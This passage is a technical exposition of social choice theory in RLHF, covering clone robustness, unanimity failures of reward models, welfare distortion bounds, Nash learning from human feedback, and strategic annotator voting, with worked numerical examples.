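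Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a general lemma in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that covers both cases. The argument above requires only that the numbers for the two directions add up to the same total for every pair, so $P(y \succ z)$ need not be a share of voters. We can therefore replace the share with 1 if a majority prefers $y$ and 0 if a majority prefers $z$. The average of these numbers over $y$'s opponents is the fraction of majority contests that $y$ wins, which is its Copeland score. The direct answer, the majority's favourite, now comes first because it wins both of its contests. More generally, a Condorcet winner comes first under this method because it wins every contest and no other response can.

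Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce annotators' labels to a majority vote and treat disagreement as noise. This is sensible if annotators agree about what is good and sometimes make mistakes, but if they disagree about that, the method records a 51 to 49 split the same way as a unanimous vote.

Small panels also can't reliably identify the majority preference when the population is closely split. If 51% of the population prefers A to B, most members of a random panel of five will prefer B about 48% of the time. Xiao and colleagues recommend using majority labels when several annotators judge each pair, but acknowledge that their method needs significantly more annotators and data than developers now collect.

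### How a paraphrase can change the winner

Borda violates Arrow's independence condition, so adding a third response can change which of two others wins. Language models make this worse because they produce many near-copies. Suppose the developer adds A′, a paraphrase of the direct answer, and everyone ranks it just below A. The 51 now rank A, A′, B, C, and the 49 rank B, C, A, A′.

| Method | A (direct) | A′ (paraphrase) | B (hedged) | C (refusal) | Winner |
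|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda without A′ | 102 | – | 149 | 49 | B |
| Borda with A′ | 202 | 102 | 198 | 98 | A |
| Weighted win rate with A′ | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.33 | B |

The winner flips from the hedged answer to the direct one. A gains 100 points from beating its own paraphrase, while B gains only 49, from the annotators who already preferred it to A. (The last row uses a correction that comes below.)

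One paraphrase is enough here because all 100 annotators prefer the original wording. If they were evenly divided between A and A′, each paraphrase would add 50 points to A and 49 to B, and changing the winner would take 48 paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues found in an experiment that in other populations one paraphrase is enough even when annotators are evenly divided between it and the original.

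The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate annotators with different tastes. Of these annotators, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. The researchers generated 1,000 comparisons, and then another 1,000 in which some descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-copy of food. They trained small neural networks as reward models and averaged the results over 20 runs. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest when restaurants were added.

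Borda scores predict this. Per 100 annotators, romance starts with 110 points, art with 100 and food with 90. Art beats food among 70 annotators, while romance beats food among only 40, so adding a second food option raises art to 170 points and romance to 150, and art wins.

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea that duplicate candidates should not affect elections. Procaccia and colleagues adapt it to reward models. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, when the developer adds a response $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response $y$, the scores of $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\delta$ and no existing response's score changes by more than $\delta$. All the scores must stay nearly the same, not just the winner. The standard method of fitting a reward model does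 not meet this condition.

Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. Imagine all possible responses as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. Each response in the data gets a weight $w$ equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In a square with responses at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy a tenth of a side away from one of the outer two. The original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, while the other two responses keep 0.34 and 0.24. The reward model then minimises

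$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The result ranks responses by their weighted win rate, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. The last row of the table applies this to the 100 annotators, giving B and C a weight of one third each and A and A′ one sixth each. The hedged answer wins again, with the same 0.66 it would have had without the paraphrase.

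A's score, however, rises from 0.51 to 0.59. The proof of robustness assumes that preferences change only gradually from one response to a similar one, so annotators are almost evenly divided between near-copies. This example breaks that assumption because everyone prefers A to A′. If annotators were evenly split between the two, A's score would stay at 0.51.

In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without the extra descriptions. However, the weights depend on how similarity is measured and which points count as possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues represented each text as a long list of numbers and first drew points from the unit cube in that space. They note that many of those points may not correspond to any reasonable answer. They also tried drawing from a narrower region around the observed texts, and romance still came first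 in both data sets.

A poor measure of similarity can give responses the wrong weights. For example, advice to take a medicine and advice not to take it can share nearly all their words. If the measure puts them close together, the method treats them as partly redundant and reduces the weight of both. Halpern and colleagues conclude that weighting reduces the need to find exact duplicates, but that the designer must still specify when two responses count as close.

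Nobody has established how often clones distort the reward models that companies use. Halpern and colleagues give good reason to expect near-copies in training data, because language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers. But near-copies do harm only where annotators disagree and two leading responses are close, and Procaccia and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

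### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If every annotator prefers response A to response B, the reward model should too. Borda guarantees this. Any annotator who prefers B to a third response C also prefers A to C, so A does at least as well as B against every other response. A also wins the direct comparison with B, so its Borda score is higher.

The guarantee depends on each response having a score of its own. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which lets it score responses that nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Luise Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that the fitted model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This holds for the Bradley–Terry penalty and for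 a broad class of other convex penalties, even if annotators compare all pairs equally often.

Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy give a simpler example, with only one annotator and three responses, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, a paper on ways to restore such guarantees. For a numerical version, suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the annotator scores each response as its warmth plus half its detail.

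| Response | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm answer | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers the warm answer to the plain one. Suppose the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1, which limits how large the scores can be. The best fit then gives detail a weight of almost 1 and warmth a weight of about 0.06, and ranks the warm answer below the plain one.

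This happens because the long answer differs greatly from the other two, almost entirely in detail. A heavy weight on detail makes the model assign high probability to the annotator's choices in those two comparisons, which greatly reduces the penalty. The warm and plain answers are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the penalty. The total penalty is 1.34 with the fitted weights and 1.68 with weights in the annotator's own proportions, so training selects the fitted weights even though they rank the warm and plain answers wrongly.

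With one consistent annotator and no limit on the weights, the mistake would disappear, because larger weights could make all three comparisons come out right with high confidence. But disagreement among annotators also limits the weights. If two thirds of annotators prefer one response to another, the penalty is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by about 0.69. When people disagree about enough kinds of difference, all the weights have to stay moderate, and the model again minimizes the total penalty by fitting the comparisons that affect it most.

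Ge and colleagues' proof starts with three responses that two groups rank in opposite orders, then adds a slightly altered copy of each. Everyone agrees on how to rank one of the copies against its original, but the two are so similar that their comparison hardly affects the fitted model, which ranks them in the wrong order.

These examples involve tiny differences, but a linear model that is wrong about a small step is also wrong about a large step in the same direction. For example, the annotator would give 5 points to a response with a detail of −10 and a warmth of 10, and would strongly prefer it to the plain answer, but the fitted model would give it about −9.4. If the training data contained no such response, nothing would correct the error, and policy optimisation would steer the language model away from answers that the annotator likes.

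### Larger models, majority labels and better data

More flexible reward models do not remove the problem in principle. Ge and colleagues' result covers linear models, and Hollender and Kraiczy extend it to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitably bounded parameters. In both cases, three annotators and two features are enough for the problem to occur.

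The examples get larger as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, the proof uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, the number grows roughly with the cube of the width. This growth suggests that the failure is harder to trigger in more flexible models, though how much harder for a real reward model is unknown. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same failure can occur in deeper networks and in transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

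Training on majority labels does not help either. Ge and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting, any rule that depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They propose leximax Copeland, which considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the response with the highest possible Copeland score first, then does the same for second place, and so on. Whenever the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can express, it returns that ranking. But developers would have to replace the usual training with a search over rankings.

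Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the data. In a linear model, a comparison depends on the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that the fitted model respects unanimity if the directions cover all possibilities evenly, every difference has the same length, and at least two annotators differ in what they value. This holds even for pairs that nobody compared, as long as all the annotators would agree about them.

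This works because of symmetry. With perfectly balanced data and weights of a fixed overall size, each annotator's penalty depends only on the angle between the model's weights and that annotator's own. If the model were wrong about a difference that everyone likes, turning its weights towards that difference would bring them closer to every annotator's and lower every penalty, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

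Both conditions are necessary. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with evenly spread directions but unequal lengths in which the model still ranks responses against everyone's preference. The three-response example shows the opposite case if its three differences are rescaled to equal length but keep their uneven directions. The fitted weights for detail and warmth become almost equal, and the warm and plain answers nearly tie. The model only barely preserves the annotator's preference because two of the three comparisons are still almost entirely about detail.

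The practical advice is to rescale the feature differences in a data set to the same length, then give more weight to rare directions or collect more comparisons in those directions. Rescaling is easy, but covering all directions evenly is hard because a language model has thousands of internal features. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights.

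Even with perfectly balanced data, the model may not follow the majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two groups have different values and one grows from 49% to 51% of the annotators, majority rule requires the model to switch entirely to that group's values, though a gradual shift may be better.

Overruled unanimous preferences will probably be rare when the voters are hundreds of annotators, because so many people seldom all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest a setting in which agreement is more common. Some developers have annotators or AI systems judge responses against a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If each principle counts as a voter, the failure means that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. The proofs establish that this can happen. It is most likely when responses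 differ in ways that are rare or slight in the training data.

### Why RLHF works anyway

Xiao and colleagues suggest why the method succeeds despite these defects. To save money, developers usually pay for only one judgment of each pair, so every label is 0 or 1. That single judgment counts as the majority for the pair, and by the lemma above, the fitted reward model follows Copeland's rule. If some response beats every other one in the data, the model ranks it first, and if all the labels agree with a single ranking, the model returns that ranking.

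Xiao and colleagues call this good behaviour "largely incidental", because it would disappear if developers collected several judgments per pair and did not reduce them to majority votes. Unanimity can still technically fail when each pair gets only one judgment. Every verdict is then unanimous, and if the verdicts form a cycle, no ranking can match them all.

The theorem is correct, but its guarantee covers only the majority among the labels, which can differ greatly from the majority of the population when each pair has one label. Suppose a different random annotator from the group of 100 judges each of the three pairs. The hedged answer wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time. The direct answer wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, even though the majority prefers it to each of the others. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle.

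Xiao and colleagues also cite labelling procedures in which one person ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. If each prompt is considered separately, its ranking is just that person's ranking, so the direct answer would come first 51% of the time and the hedged answer 49%.

Moreover, a reward model learns from many prompts at once and gives similar prompts similar scores. If thousands of nearly identical prompts each have one label per pair, the model is in effect trained on the pooled labels, 51% of which favour the direct answer and 49% the hedged one. Those shares lead to Borda. One label per pair therefore leads to Copeland's rule only to the extent that the model scores similar prompts independently, and so fails to generalise across them.

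Xiao and colleagues argue that rules for picking a winner are not enough for a language model, which produces a distribution over responses. One target they propose is, roughly, that the model should give each response in proportion to the number of annotators who rank it first. For the 100 annotators, it would give the direct answer 51% of the time, the hedged answer 49% and the refusal never. The ordinary fit with $\beta$ at 1 gives 29%, 58% and 13% respectively. They prove that RLHF does not meet this target in general.

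A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people often agree. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method has done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If annotators differ only by random mistakes, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' system for moral dilemmas.

No set of scores can match the majority's preference on every pair of responses in a Condorcet cycle, and some theoretical results seem to suggest that such cycles are nearly universal. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), by Kaizhao Liu and colleagues, that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes reward-based alignment as statistically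 fragile for this reason.

But we can infer little about which response comes first from the existence of a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle must exist when there is no Condorcet winner and can exist even when there is one. For example, among a hundred responses, three poor ones may beat each other in a circle while all three lose to the same good one. The probability of a cycle also depends on assumptions about how rankings arise, and people who share most of their standards will produce fewer cycles than people whose rankings are unrelated.

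The choice of voting rule should therefore make little difference to whether a model's code runs or its arithmetic is correct. It should matter for contested prompts, such as questions about politics or religion, jokes that offend some readers, and borderline requests that some people want answered and others want refused. On these prompts, the response most people prefer is often the last choice of others, so Borda can rank a different response first.

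## How much welfare is lost when a model learns only from comparisons?

One way to compare voting rules on contested prompts is to measure how well off they leave people on average. This average depends on how much each person likes each response, but a comparison records only which of two responses a person chose.

### Why economists add up utilities

In 1955, John Harsanyi published economists' best-known argument for judging outcomes by a sum of people's utilities. His theorem assumes that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify considering only such sums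 in its analysis of alignment.

The core of the proof starts from the assumption that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Society's utility for a lottery then depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages their expected utilities, both for each person and for society. The function from individual utilities to society's utility must therefore preserve all such averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

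The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices but gives that person ten times as much influence on an unweighted sum. Adding utilities with equal weights therefore makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Arrow rejected such comparisons between people, and nobody can tell from choices alone whether the units are the same.

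The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose two users want opposite answers and would gain equally from getting the one they want. With an equally weighted sum of utilities, a model that always gives the first user's preferred answer is no worse than one that chooses by coin toss. Anyone who finds the coin toss fairer has to reject Harsanyi's assumption that society ranks lotteries by expected utility.

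### Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

Suppose each person chooses between responses by the Bradley–Terry model, using their own utilities. A person who likes $y$ more than $y'$ by $d$ then chooses $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility.

Let $\eta$ be 10, and suppose that 70% of people prefer $y$ by 0.1 while 30% prefer $y'$ by 0.5. The first group chooses $y$ 73.1% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, so $y$ wins about 51.4% of comparisons. Yet the average utility of $y'$ is higher by $0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. If everyone instead preferred $y$ by about 0.0055, $y$ would still win 51.4% of comparisons, but it would also have the higher average utility. A developer who collects one answer per person on this pair can't tell the two populations apart, however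 many people answer.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. The second group's preference is five times as strong as the first group's, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises unless choice probabilities rise in a straight line with utility differences. If the relationship were a straight line, the win rate would reveal the average difference directly. Asking one person the same question many times would also help, because the frequency of each answer would show how strongly they feel. But developers pool answers from many people and may have only one from each.

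The example also assumes that $\eta$ is the same for everyone, which makes strength of feeling comparable between people. The 30% might choose $y'$ so consistently because they read more carefully, not because they care more. Treating consistency as strength of feeling would then give careful annotators extra weight.

### How large the loss can be

Distortion measures how much welfare a method can lose because it doesn't know people's utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average utility that a policy $\pi$ gives the population, and let $\pi_f$ be the policy that method $f$ learns from an unlimited number of comparisons. The method's distortion is

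$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_f)}$$

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the welfare that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve. This ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If utilities had a maximum of 1 and every response were worth at least 0.9 to everyone, no method could have a distortion above about 1.11. Large distortions therefore require responses that are almost worthless to most people.

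Earlier research on distortion assumed that people always choose the option they like better. Under that assumption, the distortion of any rule that returns a single winner grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, and the Borda rule's distortion is infinite. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people sometimes choose the option they like less. These choices reveal something about how strongly people feel, which allows bounds that don't depend on the number of options.

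For example, suppose again that 51 of the 100 annotators value the direct answer at 1 and the hedged one at 0.9, while the other 49 value them at 0 and 1. If everyone always chooses their favourite, the direct answer wins 51% of comparisons. With $\eta$ at 10, the 51 choose the hedged answer 27% of the time because they hardly mind which they get. The direct answer then wins only 37% of comparisons, so the majority result is the hedged answer, which also has the higher total utility, at about 95 to 51.

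These errors recover only part of the missing information. The bounds depend on the quantity

$$\kappa = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference, 1. With $\eta$ at 10, $\kappa$ is about 5, so a faint preference shifts the win rate five times as much per unit of utility as the strongest possible one. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa$ when there are many responses.

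The table compares this limit with what Gölz and colleagues' formulas imply for RLHF without the drift penalty (the KL term that keeps the trained model close to the starting one).

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, $\kappa$ | Worst case for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 4.595 | 99% | 2.34 | between 3.15 and 5.50 |
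| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

For large $\eta$, the best possible guarantee is about $\eta/2$, while RLHF's worst case lies between order $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$. Gölz and colleagues consider the middle row plausible, where people choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time. In that case, the best method guarantees at least 43% of the achievable welfare.

An example with many responses and $\eta = 10$ shows why no method can do better than $\kappa$. Suppose 4.76% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95.24% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group chooses the special response almost every time, and the second group chooses against it only 52.5% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other responses also split evenly, because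 everyone is indifferent between them. The data therefore do not reveal which response is special, and with a thousand responses a developer will almost certainly miss it. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other response.

RLHF loses more welfare because, without the penalty, it selects the Borda winner. This response beats a randomly drawn one at least half the time, which guarantees only that its welfare is at least $1/\kappa$ of the random response's. It also beats random responses at least as often as the welfare-maximising response does, but converting that win rate into a welfare bound can lose a second factor of $\kappa$, which is why $\kappa$ is squared in the upper bound.

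All these bounds assume sincere answers, and rules that remove the incentive to lie can cost further welfare.

### How the choice of pairs affects the result

With the drift penalty, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with $\eta$. The penalty can limit how often the model gives the best response, so training has to choose among responses that the reward model may have ranked incorrectly.

In an example based on Gölz and colleagues' construction, $\eta$ is 10 and there are three answers. An excellent answer is worth 1 to nearly everyone, and an adequate answer is worth 0.1. A niche answer is worth 1 to one person in 5,000, who values the other two at 0, and it is worth 0 to everyone else. The excellent answer appears in the comparison data 30,000 times as often as either of the others, so almost all the evidence about those two comes from how often they beat it. The niche answer beats it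 0.0245% of the time, because of its few devotees, and the adequate answer beats it 0.0223% of the time. The niche answer therefore gets a higher reward than the adequate one, although the adequate one wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

This mistake would be harmless if the model could give the excellent answer. But suppose the starting model gives the adequate and niche answers equally often and the excellent one almost never. The penalty lets training shift probability between the adequate and niche answers but keeps the excellent answer rare. Training then favours the niche answer, which delivers about one five-hundredth of the adequate answer's welfare.

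The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the comparison data, which consist mostly of one answer, and the starting model, which almost never gives that answer. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without such a mismatch. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since shown that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme rewards can be. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$. A thousandfold mismatch gives a $B$ of only 6.9. With no mismatch, distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

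A developer can thus avoid the worst losses by asking annotators to compare responses sampled from the starting model. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further and concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users have diverse preferences. The theorem supports this conclusion for average utility, but a model with good average utility can still serve some people badly.

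Distortion also depends on how the pairs are formed. The bounds for RLHF without the penalty assume that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If some responses tend to be paired with particular others, RLHF with the penalty can have unbounded distortion at any value of $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models by a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Under worst-case assumptions, the top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than one below it. Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how far off the actual rankings are.

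### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A method can reach the limit $\kappa$ if it works with the win rates directly and does not reduce each response to one score. The voting rule that does this is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. Define the margin between two responses as

$$M(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$$

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a game where two players choose responses $y$ and $y'$, and the first player wins $M(y,y')$ points from the second. Players may randomise. The rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage, and an optimal strategy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. In voting terms, no other lottery beats it in expected majority margin.

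When one answer beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, the lottery always picks it. If each of the 100 annotators chooses according to their ranking, the direct answer beats both the hedged answer and the refusal by a margin of 0.02. Any lottery that sometimes gives another answer loses to one that always gives the direct answer, so the direct answer receives all the weight.

In a Condorcet cycle, the rule has to choose at random. With three responses, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the margins are equal, each response gets a probability of one third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose instead that 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The margins are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so A gets one third, B one half and C one sixth. This lottery breaks even on average against each response. Against A, for example,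 it picks B half the time and loses by 0.1, and it picks C one sixth of the time and wins by 0.3.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to training a language model. In place of a reward model, it uses a preference model that estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The players' strategies are now whole policies, and training looks for

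$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With a short list of responses and no drift penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery, which a linear program can compute. With open-ended text, the model instead trains against opponents built from its own earlier versions. In practice both players also pay a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

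The proof that Nash learning meets the bound takes three steps:

1. The learned policy $\pi^*$ at least breaks even against every allowed policy, including the policy $\pi_W$ that maximises welfare. On average, then, people prefer its responses to those of $\pi_W$ at least half the time.
2. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies $\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \le \eta(Lu - \ell v)$, where $L = \tfrac14$ and $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. Averaging over people and responses gives $0 \le L\,W(\pi^*) - \ell\,W(\pi_W)$.
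3. Rearranging gives $W(\pi_W)/W(\pi^*) \le L/\ell$, and $L/\ell$ equals $\kappa$.

The argument holds for any starting model and any limit on drift, as long as the comparison is with policies that may drift equally far. It also holds no matter how the developer chooses the pairs, if annotators see every pair often enough. In the example with the niche answer, Nash learning would use the direct comparisons between the niche and adequate answers and favour the adequate one.

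### What Nash learning still gets wrong

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but other methods produce more welfare for some populations. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, suppose the utilities again total 95 for the hedged answer and 51 for the direct answer. If $\eta$ is 50, people choose so consistently that the direct answer wins narrowly, and Nash learning gives it every time. A Borda count over the three responses picks the hedged answer, which gives people almost twice as much welfare. This loss is within Nash learning's guarantee, since $\kappa$ is 25 when $\eta$ is 50.

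Nash learning can also change its output abruptly, as majority rule does. If two of the 51 annotators switch sides, the hedged answer goes from no weight to all of it. Exact duplicates of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate duplicates can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.001, so that A gets all the weight. If a paraphrase A′ is added that beats A by 0.001 and loses to B by 0.001, the three answers form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to one third.

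Another weakness is that the guarantee covers only the average over the whole population. The 49 annotators who value the direct answer at 0 get nothing when the model always gives it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that extends the guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance. A chatbot can often use information about its users, such as their settings or custom instructions, to give different people different lotteries.

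If no one belonged to two groups, the developer could run Nash learning separately on each. But a user who belongs to several groups can still receive only one lottery, and treating every combination of $K$ groups as a separate group could require up to $2^K$ training problems. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery per group and, for each user, combine the lotteries of that user's groups. One comparison from the user then updates those lotteries. With enough data, no fixed lottery has a large average advantage over the learned policy within any group, so the three-step proof above gives each group the bound $\kappa$. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups need many more users in the sample.

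The bound improves for groups whose members agree, and a group's distortion approaches 1 if almost everyone in it shares a favourite response that the drift limit allows. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure welfare. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Four coffees are a much simpler case than open-ended text, and the method can't help a group whose members can't be identified.

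### Learning more from each person

The limit $\kappa$ applies to every method only if each person gives a single comparison. In the population with one special response, a second comparison from each person would reveal which response is special. If each person's errors are independent, about 26.2% of people would choose the special response over each of two others, while only 25% would choose an ordinary response over each of two other ordinary ones.

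Most familiar voting rules would ignore this clue because they use only the win rates. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with two or more comparisons per person, the limit still holds for any rule that rarely selects a response that loses every majority contest. A slight change to the utilities makes the special response lose all its contests, so these rules rarely select it. To beat the limit, a developer must be willing to choose a response that a few people care about a great deal, even though a majority rejects it in every comparison.

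Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* what else a second comparison can reveal. Like Dai and Fleisig, they model a person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features, $\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\theta$ is the vector of the person's weights and $\phi$ is the vector of features. They assume that everyone's weight vector has the same magnitude, that people choose consistently, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction $q$ of the feature space.

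Under these assumptions, even one comparison per person is enough to maximise average utility. Consider all the directions of difference that one person approves of. They fill half of the space, centred on that person's weights, so their average points in the same direction as the weights. Averaging over the population gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[Q(q)\,q\right]$$

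where $Q(q)$ is the share of people who approve of a change in direction $q$, and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features $d$. With two features the constant is $1/\pi$. If 60% of people care only about detail and 40% only about warmth, the average over all directions is (0.6, 0.4) divided by $\pi$, and multiplying by $\pi$ recovers the average weights.

This is consistent with the earlier example in which comparisons could not identify welfare, because that example had a single pair of responses and placed no restriction on how strongly anyone felt. Ge and colleagues use many different pairs and give everyone weights of equal length, so they in effect assume that everyone cares equally about responses overall. If some people care ten times as much as others, their method does not detect the difference. It also becomes less precise as the number of features grows.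 With 4,096 features the constant is about 0.006, so dividing by it magnifies sampling errors about 160-fold.

The distribution of welfare also matters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about inequality would choose the first. The first also has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, by 4 to 3 for two people. A developer can't make such judgments from a single comparison per person. If half the people love detail and the other half hate it equally, every question splits them evenly, and the same happens if they are divided over warmth instead. The developer therefore can't tell which kind of response is divisive and which leaves everyone indifferent.

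Two comparisons from the same person solve this. Each person could compare a plain answer first with one that is more detailed and warmer, then with one that is more detailed but colder. Each person's two verdicts will match if people are divided over detail and differ if they are divided over warmth. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. A developer could then optimise any measure of welfare based on that distribution. The result extends to people who sometimes make errors, but it requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and preference data sets often discard annotators' identities.

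The developer can replace the two comparisons with a single graded question, which asks whether a person strongly prefers one response rather than just which one they prefer. If people are divided over detail, half of them will strongly prefer a much more detailed answer, while nobody will strongly prefer one that is only warmer. Ge and colleagues show that, for almost every threshold of what counts as strong, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution. The developer must control both how the two responses differ and by how much, and everyone must mean the same thing by "strongly".

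Asking people to pick the best of three responses also reveals more than asking about pairs. Suppose the responses are A, A′ and B. In one population, half the people like both A and A′ better than B, the other half like both less, and everyone is indifferent between A and A′. In another, how much a person likes one response is unrelated to how much they like the others. Votes on every pair split evenly in both populations, but when people choose the best of three, B gets half the votes in the first and a third in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtained essentially complete identification from such choices, in a model where each person's choices follow from hidden utilities and under further conditions on how those utilities vary.

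Developers can also record how long people take to answer, which requires no extra questions. Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah and colleagues study response times as evidence of strength of preference. If people decide faster when they feel more strongly, the 30% who preferred $y'$ by 0.5 would answer sooner than the 70% who preferred $y$ by 0.1. In the population where everyone barely prefers $y$, nearly all the answers would be slow, so the developer could tell the two populations apart. But people also answer slowly because a response is long or they are tired, and quickly because they haven't read it, so the developer needs a model that separates these causes from strength of preference.

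## Can people steer a model by giving false feedback, and can training prevent it?

Most of the welfare results so far assume that annotators answer sincerely. But an annotator who knows how the developer combines answers can sometimes get a model they like better by lying.

### How a bloc can beat the Borda count

In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 51 rank a direct answer (A) over a hedged answer (B) over a refusal (C), and 49 rank B over C over A. The Borda count elects the hedged answer. The 51 can prevent this if they all falsely rank the hedged answer last.

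| Reports | A (direct) | B (hedged) | C (refusal) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 102 | 149 | 49 | B |
| The 51 report A over C over B | 102 | 98 | 100 | A |
| In addition, three of the 49 report C over B over A | 102 | 95 | 103 | C |

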